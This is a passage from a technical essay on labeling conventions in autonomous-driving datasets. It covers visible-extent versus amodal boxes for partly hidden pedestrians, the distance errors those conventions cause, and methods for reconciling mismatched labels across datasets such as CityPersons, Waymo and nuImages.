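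These reasons all concern the quality of the label rather than the danger to the person. Suppose a child 1.1 meters tall is waiting to cross behind the hood of a parked car, which hides the lowest 0.9 meters of her body. Only 18% of her is visible. An adult in the same place would be 47% visible, enough for the CityPersons subset for heavily hidden people, which starts at 20%. The child is in neither that subset nor the "reasonable" one. At 25 meters, the nuScenes lidar beams are 0.58 meters apart, so there is about a one-in-three chance that a beam hits the visible 20 centimeters of her. Unless radar picks her up, she will probably be missing from the nuScenes score as well. At that distance, a car traveling at 50 km/h can no longer stop before reaching her.

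Much of the argument about label quality also supports remedies other than exclusion. When an object's position is uncertain, evaluators can loosen the matching tolerance, as Gupta and colleagues did for distant objects. They point out that knowing a distant car is approaching matters more than knowing exactly where it is, and the same is surely true of a pedestrian on a country road. If an annotator can see a person but can't place her in 3D, a box in the image would still record that she is there. An ignore region suits figures the annotator can't identify, because it at least avoids training the detector to treat them as background, which did measurable harm in the EuroCity tests.

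Excluding people is easiest to defend when no sensor can detect them, because a detector can't reasonably be expected to find them. Even then, the case for exclusion depends on how much past sensor data the software can use. The nuScenes detection task allows half a second of data, which wouldn't show a pedestrian who has been behind a van for two seconds. The tracking task allows all data since the start of the scene, so a tracker could use earlier frames of her walking behind the van to predict that she will come out at the other end. A limit based on the points in the current frame treats her the same as someone who was never visible.

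## Should a box cover the whole object or only what can be seen?

Once the guidelines call for labeling a partly hidden pedestrian, the annotator still has to decide where the box ends. A visible-extent box encloses only the part of the pedestrian visible in the image. An amodal box encloses the pedestrian's estimated full extent, including whatever a parked car or the edge of the image hides. (Psychologists use "amodal" for the perception of a whole object when only part of it is in view.) The two boxes are nearly the same for someone standing in the open and differ most for people emerging from behind parked cars.

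### How annotators draw each kind of box

An annotator draws a visible-extent box by moving its four edges inward until they touch the person's outermost visible pixels. Software can do the same if it has the person's outline. Drawing the box takes little judgment, and a reviewer can check it against the image.

An amodal box covers the whole object, so annotators have to guess the extent of any hidden parts. Annotators for *MOTChallenge* (2020), a benchmark for tracking people in video, base this guess on the person's expected size, shadow and reflection, and on earlier and later frames. If the image border cuts someone off, the box extends beyond it. Otherwise the box fits the body closely, so the box of a person walking past the camera widens and narrows with every stride.

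CityPersons gives annotators much less freedom. The annotator draws a line from the top of the head to the midpoint between the feet, and software centers a box on the line with a width of 0.41 times its height. An adult 1.7 meters tall gets a box 0.70 meters wide, whether standing or striding. Zhang and colleagues chose this method because earlier work had shown that detectors learn better from well-aligned examples. The annotator may still be unable to see the top of the head or the feet. *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016), which describes a relabeling of Caltech Pedestrians by the same method, says annotators "must hallucinate head and feet" that are out of view.

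A fixed box shape suits only upright people. CityPersons therefore gives seated people and people in unusual postures only a visible-extent box, so the dataset contains both conventions. WiderPerson uses the head-to-feet line for most pedestrians but lets annotators choose the box's proportions for heavily hidden ones. CrowdHuman (2018), a dataset of crowd scenes, uses no fixed ratio because people's poses vary so much.

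Caltech and CityPersons store a full box and a visible box for each pedestrian. In CityPersons, software fits the visible box to the existing Cityscapes outline, so annotators don't have to draw it. *CrowdHuman* annotators draw the full box first, then use cropped images to add a visible box and a head box.

Zhang and colleagues measure how much of a person is hidden by comparing the areas of the two boxes, but the fixed shape distorts this measure. A fully visible adult 0.5 meters wide fills only 72% of a 0.70-meter box and so, if the formula is taken literally, counts as 28% hidden. Someone 0.35 meters wide, seen from the side, would count as 50% hidden and fall outside the "reasonable" subset, which allows 35%. They report that fewer than 30% of CityPersons pedestrians are fully visible, compared with more than 60% in Caltech. Some of that difference may come from the formula rather than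 from busier streets.

For 3D labels, annotators can use frames that show more of the object to size the box in frames that show less. The size of a nuScenes cuboid stays the same for the whole track, according to Fong and colleagues, so one clear view of a cyclist can set the size for frames in which a van hides half of the bicycle. Kognic's *Pedestrian tool*, a beta feature for small moving objects, also combines evidence from several frames. The annotator places a cylinder around the person, moves ahead by one frame or by half a second to a second, and places another. The software then uses the lidar points inside the cylinders to build a consistent series of boxes.

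Sometimes the convention is a software setting rather than a written rule. Kognic lets project managers limit how far annotators may draw beyond the edge of an image, and a limit of zero forces every box to stop at the border. Someone who reads only the guideline document would not know which limit applied.

### The convention in each dataset

| Labels | Convention |
|---|---|
| KITTI | amodal |
| Caltech Pedestrians, CityPersons | both |
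| Waymo camera boxes | visible extent |
| Waymo and nuScenes cuboids | amodal |
| nuImages, EuroCity Persons | probably amodal, unconfirmed |
| BDD100K | unconfirmed |

The KITTI entry is based on *CrowdHuman* and the paper by Zhang and colleagues, which agree. Readers who rely on the last two rows should check those datasets' own instructions. The question matters less for nuImages because every image also has object masks, from which software can compute a box around the visible part of each object.

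Waymo labels camera images and lidar data independently, so the two labels for a pedestrian behind a parked car can differ. The camera box ends where the car begins, while the lidar cuboid should reach the ground. Projecting the cuboid into the image would therefore not reproduce the camera box. Matching identity numbers connect the two labels, but not for every object, since a person may be visible to one sensor and hidden from the other.

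### A pedestrian with hidden legs

Suppose a person 1.7 meters tall stands 20 meters away, and a parked car hides the lower 0.8 meters. The usual way to compare two boxes is intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the area they cover together. If both boxes have the same width *w*, then

IoU = 0.9*w* / 1.7*w* = 0.53

Many benchmarks require an IoU of at least 0.5, so a visible-extent box would just pass as a match for the amodal one. It would fail if the amodal box had the fixed CityPersons shape and the visible width were 0.5 meters, because the IoU would then be (0.9 × 0.5) / (1.7 × 0.70), or 0.38.

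The larger problem is distance. A camera with focal length *f*, in pixels, shows a point that is *d* meters below it and *Z* meters away at

*y* = *fd* / *Z*

pixels below the horizon. Software that assumes the lower edge of the box touches flat ground sets *d* to the camera's height, here 1.5 meters. But the lower edge of the visible-extent box is 0.8 meters above the ground, so *d* is really 0.7 meters. The estimated distance is

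*Z*′ = *f* × 1.5 / *y* = 20 × 1.5 / 0.7 ≈ 43 meters

A car traveling at 50 km/h needs about 28 meters to stop, so it would reach the pedestrian even though the estimate indicates room to spare.

At 43 meters, the visible 0.9 meters would correspond to a height of 1.93 meters, which is tall but believable, unlike the impossible height computed for a figure on a raised poster. Estimating distance from the height of the box doesn't help much either. Software that assumes a height of 1.7 meters would place the person at 20 × 1.7 / 0.9, or about 38 meters, so both methods would give roughly the same wrong distance.

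An amodal box would have to be drawn very badly to cause as large an error as a box that covers only the visible part. If the annotator places the feet 10 centimeters too high, the estimated distance is 21.4 meters, and if they place them 10 centimeters too low, it is 18.8 meters.

Boxes that stop at the image border cause a similar error at close range. If the image extends 400 pixels below the horizon and *f* is 1,200 pixels, the nearest visible ground is 4.5 meters away. The feet of someone standing 2 meters in front of the camera are below the image, so the distance estimated from a box cut off at the border would be 4.5 meters.

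Visible-extent boxes can also give the wrong speed. Suppose a bicycle 1.8 meters long rides out from behind a van at 4 meters per second. The front edge of the visible box moves at that speed, but the rear edge stays at the van's bumper, so the center of the box moves at only 2 meters per second for the 0.45 seconds it takes the whole bicycle to come into view.

Lidar removes most of the distance error. It measures 20 meters from pulses that reflect off the pedestrian's chest, whatever the shape of the box in the camera image. A camera-based detector can also learn to estimate distance directly, without relying on the box's lower edge. The convention therefore matters most for systems that calculate distance from the position of the feet in a single camera's image.

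### Bags, umbrellas, mirrors and doors

Whichever convention a dataset uses, its instructions must also define what counts as part of the object. Waymo's box for a pedestrian includes a held child and small carried items but, according to the rules that Vats and colleagues reprint, leaves out carried objects longer than 2 meters.

Under this limit, carrying a longer object can make the box narrower. A person carrying a 1.9-meter board crosswise gets a box 1.9 meters wide. With a 2.5-meter ladder, the box covers only the person, perhaps 0.5 meters across, and the ladder extends a meter beyond it on each side. A vehicle that kept 0.9 meters away from the box would hit the ladder. The rule may be sensible for teaching a detector what people look like, since few pedestrians carry ladders, but it removes information about how much room a passing vehicle needs to leave.

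The next table uses rough sizes for typical objects.

| Item | Treatment | Effect on clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Open umbrella | in Waymo's box | adds about 25 cm on each side, at head height |
| Handbag or held child | in Waymo's box | adds little |
| Carried object over 2 m | outside Waymo's box | can leave 75 cm or more uncovered on each side |
| Pushed bicycle or cart | outside Waymo's box | can leave about a meter uncovered in front |
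| Vehicle's side mirrors | outside the box in Kognic's example | leaves about 20 cm uncovered on each side |
| Open car door | does not fit a cuboid of constant size | can leave about a meter uncovered on one side |

Including an item in the box can also distort distance estimates. If an umbrella raises the top of the box from 1.7 to 2.1 meters, software that estimates distance from height will put a person 20 meters away at about 16 meters. The head-to-foot line in CityPersons avoids this error because it excludes the umbrella, but the box then doesn't show how much space the umbrella takes up.

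Kognic mentions mirrors only to illustrate what a guideline might contain, so the example isn't evidence of what its customers require. Excluding mirrors is fairly harmless because nearly every car has mirrors of similar size and a planner can add a fixed margin. Doors are harder because they open and close. If a cuboid must keep one size throughout a track, the annotator can either leave out an open door or include the space it takes up in every frame, even when the door is closed. A permanent one-meter margin for doors would prevent a vehicle from passing parked cars on many streets. A separate box or an attribute for an open door would solve this problem and indicate that someone may be about to step out.

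### Experiments

Zhang and colleagues trained the same type of detector on two versions of the CityPersons labels and scored both detectors on amodal boxes. The table gives log-average miss rates for pedestrians in the "reasonable" subset.

| Training labels | Tested on CityPersons | Tested on Caltech |
|---|---|---|
| Visible-extent boxes | 22.5% | 37.5% |
| Amodal boxes and ignore regions | 15.1% | 26.9% |

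On CityPersons, the ignore regions account for 1.2 points of the improvement and the boxes for 6.2. The team does not separate the two effects for Caltech.

This is a large difference, but the test favored the amodal labels, because a detector trained on visible-extent boxes was scored against full-body ones. In the "reasonable" subset of CityPersons, the visible box has at least 65% of the area of the full one, so a perfect visible-extent box would usually still count as correct at an IoU of 0.5, but with much less room for error. Zhang and colleagues attribute the Caltech result to Caltech's labels also being aligned full-body boxes. The experiment shows that training and test labels should follow the same convention. To show that amodal boxes produce a better detector, it would also have had to score both versions on a neutral measure, such as whether the detector found the person at all.

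The same paper also shows how much the miss rate depends on the box precision required. A detector trained on Caltech missed 5.8% of pedestrians in the relabeled Caltech test set when a match required an IoU of 0.5, and 30.6% when it required 0.75. Most of these pedestrians were largely visible. When a person's legs are hidden, even two annotators' boxes might not reach an IoU of 0.75 with each other.

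There is surprisingly little evidence on that last point. *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* compares the old and new Caltech labels by the median IoU between each set and the correct detections of several detectors. The new labels were better aligned, but this measures the quality of whole sets of labels, not how closely two people agree on the position of a hidden foot. A simple, direct test would be to cover the legs of fully visible pedestrians, ask several annotators to draw amodal boxes, and compare the boxes with the original images.

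Researchers have also used software to estimate the hidden part of an object. *Amodal Completion and Size Constancy in Natural Scenes* (2015) describes a system that finds an object's visible box and then predicts the amodal box from it. The baseline uses the visible box unchanged as its amodal prediction. A detection counts as correct only if both boxes exceed an IoU of 0.5 with their labels, so an accurate amodal box cannot make up for a poor visible one.

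The latest work, *AmodalBox* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), does this in 3D. It labels driving data automatically by generating a complete 3D model of each object from the image in which the object appears largest. The software matches views of this model with the camera images, uses the matches to connect points on the model with lidar points, and calculates the scale, position and heading that fit them best. It combines points from many frames for stationary objects, and fixes the scale of moving objects in a single frame so that their size stays constant along the track. Finally, it fits a cuboid around the whole model, including the side that no sensor recorded.

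The team trained detectors on these labels and measured their average precision against human labels in nuScenes. OpenBox, an earlier labeler by some of the same researchers, fits pedestrian boxes tightly to the observed points.

| Labeling method | Vehicles | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBox | 40.9% | 62.7% | 5.2% |
| AmodalBox | 59.5% | 46.7% | 25.1% |
| AmodalBox, with sparse pedestrians fitted to observed points | 60.1% | 62.0% | 26.6% |

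Estimating the full shape greatly improved results for vehicles and cyclists but worsened them for pedestrians. Lee and colleagues attribute the decline to sparse data, since 79% of the labeled pedestrians have at most 15 lidar points, which leaves too few matches to position the model. When a pedestrian has 16 points or more, the method detects 96 to 99% of them. Estimating the full shape also has less potential benefit for pedestrians, because the hidden side of a standing person is only a few tens of centimeters deep, whereas a lidar that records only the back of a car leaves more than 4 meters of length to estimate.

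On Waymo data, where the score depends on how much the cuboids overlap, the result for pedestrians was worse. At an IoU of 0.5, average precision was 6.4% with AmodalBox labels and 17.1% with OpenBox labels. Training on both sets raised it to 20.7%, which suggests that each method labels some pedestrians well that the other does not.

The nuScenes average precision score matches boxes by their centers, so it depends little on their size. When Lee and colleagues removed the part of their method that keeps sizes realistic, the score on 50 scenes rose from 31.4% to 32.0%, but the share of boxes with more than 20 times the typical volume for their class rose from 0.05% to 0.72%. A good score is therefore poor evidence that a detector estimates object size accurately.

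The human labels in these tests are also an imperfect reference, because annotators are partly guessing when they draw a cuboid for a pedestrian with only a few lidar points.

### A guess about the whole or a measurement of a part

The main advantage of visible-extent boxes is that people can verify them. They also help detectors separate people in crowds. Most detectors delete one of two detections that overlap heavily, assuming both are the same person. If two adults stand almost in line with the camera, 0.2 meters apart sideways, their CityPersons boxes have an IoU of about 0.55, and a detector with a common cutoff of 0.5 will report only one of them. With visible-extent boxes, the detector would keep both, because the visible part of the person behind is a narrow strip that barely overlaps the person in front. This is one reason *CrowdHuman* also stores head boxes, which seldom overlap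 much even in a crowd.

An amodal box can also give a false impression of certainty. In the hidden-legs example, nearly half of the box shows the car, and the label doesn't distinguish the observed edges from the guessed one. A detector trained on many such boxes learns to extend the box to include legs below any upper body it finds. This is usually right, but it would be wrong for a child sitting on a wall behind the car, or for a wheelchair user, whose feet are much closer to the head than a standing adult's.

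For driving, though, a fairly accurate guess about the whole body is more useful than an exact measurement of part of it, because a vehicle has to avoid all the space a person occupies, including legs its sensors can't currently detect. In the hidden-legs example, a 10-centimeter error in the guess changes the estimated distance by less than 1.5 meters, while using the visible edge changes it by 23 meters. The case for guessing is weaker when lidar supplies the distance, and weaker still for a pedestrian with only a few lidar points, as Lee and colleagues found.

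Storing both boxes avoids having to choose. The planner can use the full box, reviewers can check the visible one, and comparing the two gives a measure of how much is hidden, which benchmarks use to set their visibility limits. Engineers can also convert the dataset to either convention later without guessing. The second box adds little work when masks already exist, as in CityPersons, but for CrowdHuman, annotators had to go back and draw another box for every person.

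Waymo also labels some of its data more precisely. Annotators mark up to 14 points on the body, including the ankles, and record whether each one is visible or hidden. An ankle point shows approximately where the person meets the ground, and an engineer can tell from the visibility mark whether the annotator saw the ankle or had to guess. Waymo has released these points for about 172,600 labeled objects in camera images but only about 10,000 in lidar data.

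## What happens when datasets with different rules are combined or compared?

Labeling is expensive, so engineers often train one detector on several datasets. They also test detectors on data from other cities to see how well the detectors work on unfamiliar streets. Both practices work best when a label means the same thing in every dataset. An annotation mismatch is a difference between two sets of labels caused by their labeling rules, not by labeling errors.

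### How correct labels contradict each other

Liao, Acuna and colleagues (2024), in *Transferring Labels to Solve Annotation Mismatches Across Object Detection Datasets*, looked for mismatches among five real and two synthetic datasets. On their project page, they ask visitors to find the errors in the cyclist and bicycle labels of six images from Cityscapes, Waymo and nuImages, although every label is correct under its own dataset's rules.

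Some contradictions come from class boundaries, such as whether a rider and a bicycle share a class. Others come from how much of an object a box covers. Liao and colleagues report that nuImages annotators were instructed to estimate the hidden parts of objects, which supports treating those boxes as amodal, while Waymo's camera boxes cover only the visible parts. Datasets also leave out different objects. For example, nuImages has boxes for bicycles parked on the sidewalk, but Waymo does not.

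Labels derived from another sensor are a less obvious cause. To get image boxes for nuScenes, Liao and colleagues projected its cuboids into the camera images, which made many boxes too large. A cuboid 0.7 meters wide and deep, turned 45 degrees to the camera, is 0.99 meters across, so the box around it is about 40% too wide. Projection also creates boxes for people hidden from the camera. Synthetic images have a similar problem, because the software that draws a street has the position of every object, including those behind walls.

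To measure the mismatches, Liao and colleagues had expert annotators resize or remove boxes in 114 to 150 images from each of three datasets to match another dataset's rules.

| Original labels | Rules applied | Boxes per image before | Boxes per image after |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, ten classes | nuImages | 6.85 | 4.95 |
| Mapillary Vistas, cyclists | Waymo | 2.11 | 0.87 |
| nuImages, cyclists | Waymo | 1.42 | 0.14 |

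The nuScenes "before" figure equals the average for the full dataset, so the two columns may not describe exactly the same images. In the last row, nine in ten nuImages boxes have no counterpart under Waymo's rules, largely because of parked bicycles. An engineer could remove most of these without redrawing any boxes, since nuImages records whether each bicycle has a rider.

The team also treated the original labels as a detector's output and scored them against the corrected labels using mean average precision (mAP), which is average precision averaged over classes. The projected nuScenes boxes scored only 24.4%.

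### A perfect detector under another dataset's rules

Suppose a test set shows 100 people, of whom 8 are riding bicycles and 5 others are far away. Dataset A's rules count riders as pedestrians and leave the 5 distant people unlabeled. Dataset B's rules put riders in a separate class and label the distant people as pedestrians. The test set therefore has 95 pedestrians under A's rules and 92 under B's, but only 87 people are labeled as pedestrians under both.

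A detector that follows A's rules perfectly reports 95 pedestrians. Scored against B's labels, it has

precision = 87/95 = 91.6%

recall = 87/92 = 94.6%

A perfect detector for B, scored on A, gets the same two figures with precision and recall swapped. Both detectors are correct by their own rules, but someone who saw only the scores might well blame the errors on the other city's streets. If B's scoring code ignored riders, the first detector's precision would rise to 100%, but its recall would stay at 94.6%.

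Differences in box extent lower the scores more per person, because each mismatch counts as both a false alarm and a miss. If 10 of the 87 people are half hidden, and A's amodal boxes overlap too little with B's visible-extent boxes to count as matches, precision falls to 77/95, or 81.1%, and recall to 77/92, or 83.7%.

If a detector is trained on equal numbers of riders from A and B, half of the riders are labeled as pedestrians, so the best pedestrian score for a rider is 0.5 unless the detector can distinguish A's images from B's. It probably can. In *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*, Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues (2026) asked 78 people whether pairs of images came from the same dataset, and 84% of their answers were right. A detector that picks up the same clues can learn to apply A's rule to A's images and B's rule to B's. It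 would do well on both test sets, but it would be hard to predict how it would label riders seen through a third camera.

Results from simply pooling datasets are mixed. In *Descriptor* (2026), a study of finding people in infrared and color images, a model trained on several datasets together did best on each of them. In *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection* (2025), lidar detectors trained on several datasets did worse than those trained on one. Those datasets differ in their lidars as well as their labels, so the second result can't be attributed to the labeling rules alone.

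### One set of images under four sets of labels

The surest way to isolate the effect of a labeling rule is to change the rule and keep the same images. Chan, Li and colleagues (2024) did this in *The inconvenient truth of ground truth errors in automotive datasets*. They used KITTI MoSeg, a set of 1,449 video frames from KITTI with boxes around cars and vans. Its creators had derived the boxes from KITTI's 3D labels, and some were empty. The study includes no pedestrians or cyclists, but it is the most direct test available of how a written labeling rule affects a detector.

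Chan and colleagues labeled the frames again under three written criteria:

- Strict: box the visible part of any vehicle if more than 20% of one side shows and the box is at least 15 pixels wide and high.
- Best effort: box the visible part of every vehicle the annotator can identify.
- Clean-up: keep the original boxes, but delete those that contain no vehicle or a completely hidden one.

The original labels have 7,459 boxes, the strict ones 7,756, the best-effort ones 9,530 and the cleaned-up ones 6,829. The team trained three detectors on each version and scored each trained detector on all four versions of the test labels. These are the mAP scores for Faster R-CNN at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

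| Training labels | Tested on strict | Tested on best effort | Tested on clean-up | Tested on original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 83.3% | 82.5% | 84.2% | 76.1% |
| Best effort | 84.4% | 85.3% | 86.7% | 78.0% |
| Clean-up | 77.9% | 79.6% | 88.8% | 80.6% |
| Original | 79.6% | 80.9% | 88.2% | 80.2% |

Which training labels are better depends on who labeled the test set. Detectors trained on the best-effort labels score 4.4 points higher than those trained on the original labels when tested on best-effort labels, but 2.2 points lower when tested on the original ones. In the bottom row, deleting bad boxes from the test set raises the score of the detector trained on the original labels by 8 points, although the detector itself is unchanged.

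The other two detectors scored highest on every test when trained on best-effort labels. For DETR, a transformer-based detector, the gain over the original labels reached 14.7 points on the strict test. Cleaning up DETR's training labels lowered its score by 3 to 4 points on every test. Chan and colleagues suggest that DETR needs more data than the smaller set of boxes provides, or that the erroneous boxes help it generalize. For the third detector, YOLOv5, three of the four scores are identical for the original and strict training labels. That looks like a copying error, so the YOLOv5 comparisons deserve less weight.

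The images are the same throughout, so the differences in this table can't come from the city, the camera or the weather. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a rule's wording, because the best-effort version has 40% more training boxes than the original, and more examples usually help. One of the paper's authors also made that version's labels, and another annotator might have produced different results. Chan and colleagues found about 10% of the labels open to interpretation even under written criteria. Their 3-pixel tolerance, for example, allows a 15-pixel box to cover 44% more area than it should.

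### Tests in which everything changes at once

In most comparisons between datasets, the annotation rules, streets and cameras all differ at once. Zhang and colleagues trained pedestrian detectors on three datasets and measured their log-average miss rates on each.

| Test set | Trained on Caltech | Trained on KITTI | Trained on CityPersons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech | 10.3% | 46.9% | 21.2% |
| KITTI | 10.5% | 8.4% | 8.7% |
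| CityPersons | 46.9% | 51.2% | 12.8% |

When tested on CityPersons, a detector trained on Caltech missed almost four times as many people as one trained on CityPersons. Zhang and colleagues attribute the strong results from training on CityPersons to the dataset's size, variety and box quality, but don't separate the three effects. Their experiment comparing visible-extent and amodal boxes on the same training images suggests that labels can account for a large part of the difference.

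Scoring is also stricter in CityPersons than in Caltech. The 2022 paper *Pedestrian Detection*, not to be confused with the 2011 work of the same name, reports 0.32 people per image in Caltech and 6.47 in CityPersons. The miss rate is measured at a fixed number of false alarms per image. At 0.1 per image, a detector may raise one false alarm for every 3 people in Caltech but only one for every 65 in CityPersons. This difference would affect any comparison between the two datasets even if they labeled pedestrians the same way.

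*Generalizable Pedestrian Detection* (2020) compares specialized pedestrian detectors with general-purpose ones. In one comparison, the general-purpose Faster R-CNN had nearly twice the error of the specialized BGCNet on the dataset used for training, but did better on a different dataset. BGCNet may have overfitted to the training dataset's annotation conventions, but overfitting to that dataset's camera and type of street would have the same effect.

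Chakraborty and colleagues tried to separate the effect of different labels from the effect of different images. They trained Faster R-CNN on Cityscapes, BDD100K and two collections of everyday photographs, COCO and Objects365, and tested each model on all four. They scored the results twice, first on classes with the same name in the training and test sets, and then after renaming each predicted class to the most similar class in the test set. They measured the similarity of the names with CLIP, a language-and-image model. Renaming added only 1.2 to 3.6 points of mAP, and the team concluded that differences in the images matter most in the hardest cases.

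The conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. Renaming classes doesn't change any boxes or add missing ones. It also can't fix the mismatch between two classes that share a name but differ in meaning. For example, "person" includes people on bicycles in COCO but not in Cityscapes, yet CLIP receives the same word for both. The paper's main table and text also disagree about which dataset in each pair was used for training, and two pairs that gain at most 3 points in the main table gain 25 and 15 points in a later one.

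To separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the city and camera, researchers would need the same images labeled under both sets of rules, plus images from another city and camera labeled under one of them. These effects may not simply add up, however. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detection in new environments, describes them as interacting, for instance when a detector trains on its own output and carries one dataset's annotation conventions into another.

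### Shared taxonomies

One remedy is to convert every dataset to a single shared list of classes. *MSeg* (Lambert, Liu and colleagues, 2021) did this for seven datasets that label every pixel with a class, including Cityscapes, BDD100K, COCO and Mapillary Vistas. It reduced their combined 316 classes to 194.

When one dataset divides a class more finely than another, the datasets can be combined by merging the finer classes or splitting the coarser one. Merging takes one line of code but discards the finer distinction, while splitting requires someone to relabel every object in the coarser class. "Person" in COCO and ADE20K corresponds to four classes in Mapillary Vistas: person, bicyclist, motorcyclist and other rider. To combine these datasets in MSeg, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk assigned each outlined person to one of the four. Five workers judged each batch, and at least a tenth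 of its questions were tests with known answers. Altogether, workers relabeled 221,323 outlines, and the project took more than 1.34 years of annotators' time.

The team kept the original outlines. If two classes overlapped without one containing the other, the team marked the pixels as unlabeled. It merged finer classes if workers could not reliably tell them apart in an image.

The team then tested models on datasets left out of training. The scores are mean IoU, the overlap between predicted and labeled pixels averaged over classes. The last column is the harmonic mean of the scores on these three driving datasets and three others. The harmonic mean gives heavy weight to low scores.

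| Training labels | CamVid | WildDash | KITTI | All six test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pooling | 56.3% | 55.9% | 61.6% | 33.1% |
| Shared taxonomy | 82.0% | 62.7% | 65.5% | 57.6% |
| Shared taxonomy and relabeled objects | 83.3% | 62.0% | 67.0% | 59.2% |

The shared taxonomy accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Part of that gain comes from scoring rather than learning, because the simple-pooling model got credit for a class only if its name exactly matched the test set's. Relabeling 221,323 objects added 1.6 points overall but slightly lowered the WildDash score. These scores are averaged over classes, so they are a poor measure of performance on riders in particular. Separating riders from pedestrians may matter more for planning than for the average score.

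Merging classes can lower a model's score on a benchmark that keeps them separate. In a 2020 competition, the organizers scored the MSeg model on 65 Mapillary Vistas classes, 19 of which Lambert and colleagues had merged into broader ones. The model got zero on those 19 and 34.2% overall. On the remaining 46 classes it scored 48.3%, ahead of the competition winner's 43.5%.

A shared taxonomy is also hard to extend. According to *Automatic universal taxonomies for multi-domain semantic segmentation* (2022), MSeg leaves out 61 classes to limit the work, and adding one would mean relabeling all seven datasets by hand.

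### Partial-label losses and separate output heads

A partial-label loss avoids relabeling by treating a coarse label as incomplete rather than wrong. The detector has an output for every fine class, and the loss adds up the probabilities of all fine classes that the label could mean. Suppose the detector gives someone a probability of 0.6 for bicyclist, 0.1 for motorcyclist and 0.3 for pedestrian. If the label is "rider", which could mean bicyclist or motorcyclist, the loss uses their combined probability of 0.7.

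| Label | Classes it could mean | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| "Bicyclist" | bicyclist | −ln 0.6 = 0.51 |
| "Rider", as in Cityscapes | bicyclist, motorcyclist | −ln 0.7 = 0.36 |
| "Person", as in COCO | all three | −ln 1.0 = 0 |

The COCO label no longer contradicts the other two, but the detector can't learn the difference between a rider and a pedestrian from it. It has to learn this from the datasets with finer labels, and if those contain only German streets, every example labeled as a rider will come from a German street. *Multi-domain semantic segmentation with overlapping labels* (2021) tested this kind of loss on the original labels of the seven MSeg collections, which have 294 classes. The result was competitive with training on MSeg's relabeled data, even when scored only on MSeg's 194 classes.

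Omissions need different treatment because an unlabeled object could belong to any class. *Object Detection with a Unified Label Space from Multiple Datasets* (Zhao et al., 2020) gives the example of faces, which one dataset labels and another treats as background. The paper's training loss combines existing labels with a detector's predictions of the missing ones. Those predictions add noise, and an object that the rules deliberately leave unlabeled, such as a mannequin, is indistinguishable from one whose label is missing.

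Another approach is to share most of the detector's layers across datasets but give each dataset its own final stage, or output head, which learns that dataset's classes and boxes. *Bridging Annotation Gaps* (Kennerley, Schönlieb and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the standard designs. The labels don't have to change, so the training data keeps all its distinctions. On the road, however, one head may output a cyclist where another outputs a rider and a bicycle, and the planner needs a single answer. If engineers keep only one head, the detector will have that dataset's omissions as well as its classes.

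### Translating labels from one dataset to another

Liao and colleagues built a program that rewrites a source dataset's labels in the style of a target dataset. It uses a two-stage detector. The first stage proposes regions that may contain objects, and the second adjusts or rejects them. A first stage trained on the source dataset proposes source-style boxes even in target images. The correct target labels for those images are known, so the second stage can learn to convert one style into the other. The team then gives the second stage the source dataset's human labels instead of the proposals, and it reshapes or drops each box.

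They then trained ordinary detectors on the target data plus the source data, with and without translation. The mAP figures are for Faster R-CNN.

| Source and target | Target data only | Source added, original labels | Source added, translated labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes to nuImages | 30.9% | 41.3% | 42.6% |
| Synscapes (synthetic) to Cityscapes | 25.8% | 38.7% | 39.7% |
| A private synthetic dataset to nuImages | 40.1% | 47.9% | 48.9% |
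| Mapillary Vistas and nuImages to Waymo, cyclists only | 23.6% | 31.1% | 32.7% |

Adding images raised scores by 7.5 to 13 points even with the wrong labels, and translating the labels added another 1 to 1.6 points. YOLOv3, a single-stage detector, gained more from translation, between 2 and 3.6 points. Across three detectors, translation added an average of 1.88 points, or 2.65 when a match required an IoU of 0.75. This larger gain would be expected if translation mainly improves how well the boxes fit. Translation also beat two methods designed to make features from the two sets of images similar, by 1.6 and 1.2 points on average.

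The first row best isolates the effect of the labels, because nuScenes and nuImages share sensors and have similar instructions, and differ mainly in that nuScenes boxes are projected from 3D. The other rows also compare original and translated labels on identical images, but the target's streets and cameras differ from the source's. The gains probably understate the harm from mismatched labels, since the translation was far from perfect. It raised the mAP of nuScenes boxes, measured against the experts' corrections, from 24.4% to 44.4%. Across methods, however, closer agreement with the experts did not reliably produce a better detector.

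This method can delete or reshape a box, but it can't add one or change a box's class. It also handles borderline cases poorly. Under Waymo's instructions, someone getting onto a bicycle becomes a cyclist once they reach the riding position. In one Mapillary Vistas image of a person walking a bicycle, the method kept the "cyclist" label that Waymo's rules would remove.

Kennerley and colleagues extended the idea to several source datasets at once and to changes of class, so their program can convert a Waymo cyclist label into Cityscapes rider and bicycle labels. They first train a detector on each dataset and run it on all the others. A second model then combines these predictions with the human labels. With 3,000 images from each dataset, average precision rose from 55.2% to 59.6% on Cityscapes, from 39.2% to 41.5% on nuImages and from 44.6% to 47.9% on Waymo.

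The baseline in these comparisons used only the target dataset, so the gains combine the effects of more images and better-matched labels. To help separate these effects, another test used a detector trained on the target dataset to label the extra images, ignoring the human labels. The scores were 56.9%, 40.6% and 45.6%. The translated human labels therefore scored 0.9 to 2.7 points higher than the automatic ones.

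An error analysis in the appendix to the 2026 version of *Mind the Gap* (Kennerley, Aviles-Rivero and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that classes were easier to match than box extents. On Cityscapes, adding either automatic or translated labels reduced the score lost to missed objects from 24.7 points to about 15.8. Translation reduced class errors compared with automatic labels, but errors in box position took 6.8 points off the score, compared with 5.2 when no data was added.

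Translating labels to fit another dataset's rules also carries over that dataset's omissions. If the target rules exclude parked bicycles, the program deletes their labels from the source data, and thousands of correctly labeled bicycles become background in the combined training set. Engineers who keep the original labels can restore them later, but a detector trained on the translated labels will already have learned to ignore parked bicycles.

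## Do annotators and automatic labelers follow the written rules?

Comparisons between datasets assume that the labels follow the written rules, but annotators have to interpret those rules, and quality checkers may change the resulting labels. Detectors are trained only on the final labels, without the rules.

Suppose annotators get a rule wrong in a share *e* of the cases it covers, checkers correct a share *c* of those errors, and checkers also spoil a share *f* of the labels that were right. The share of wrong labels is then

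*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

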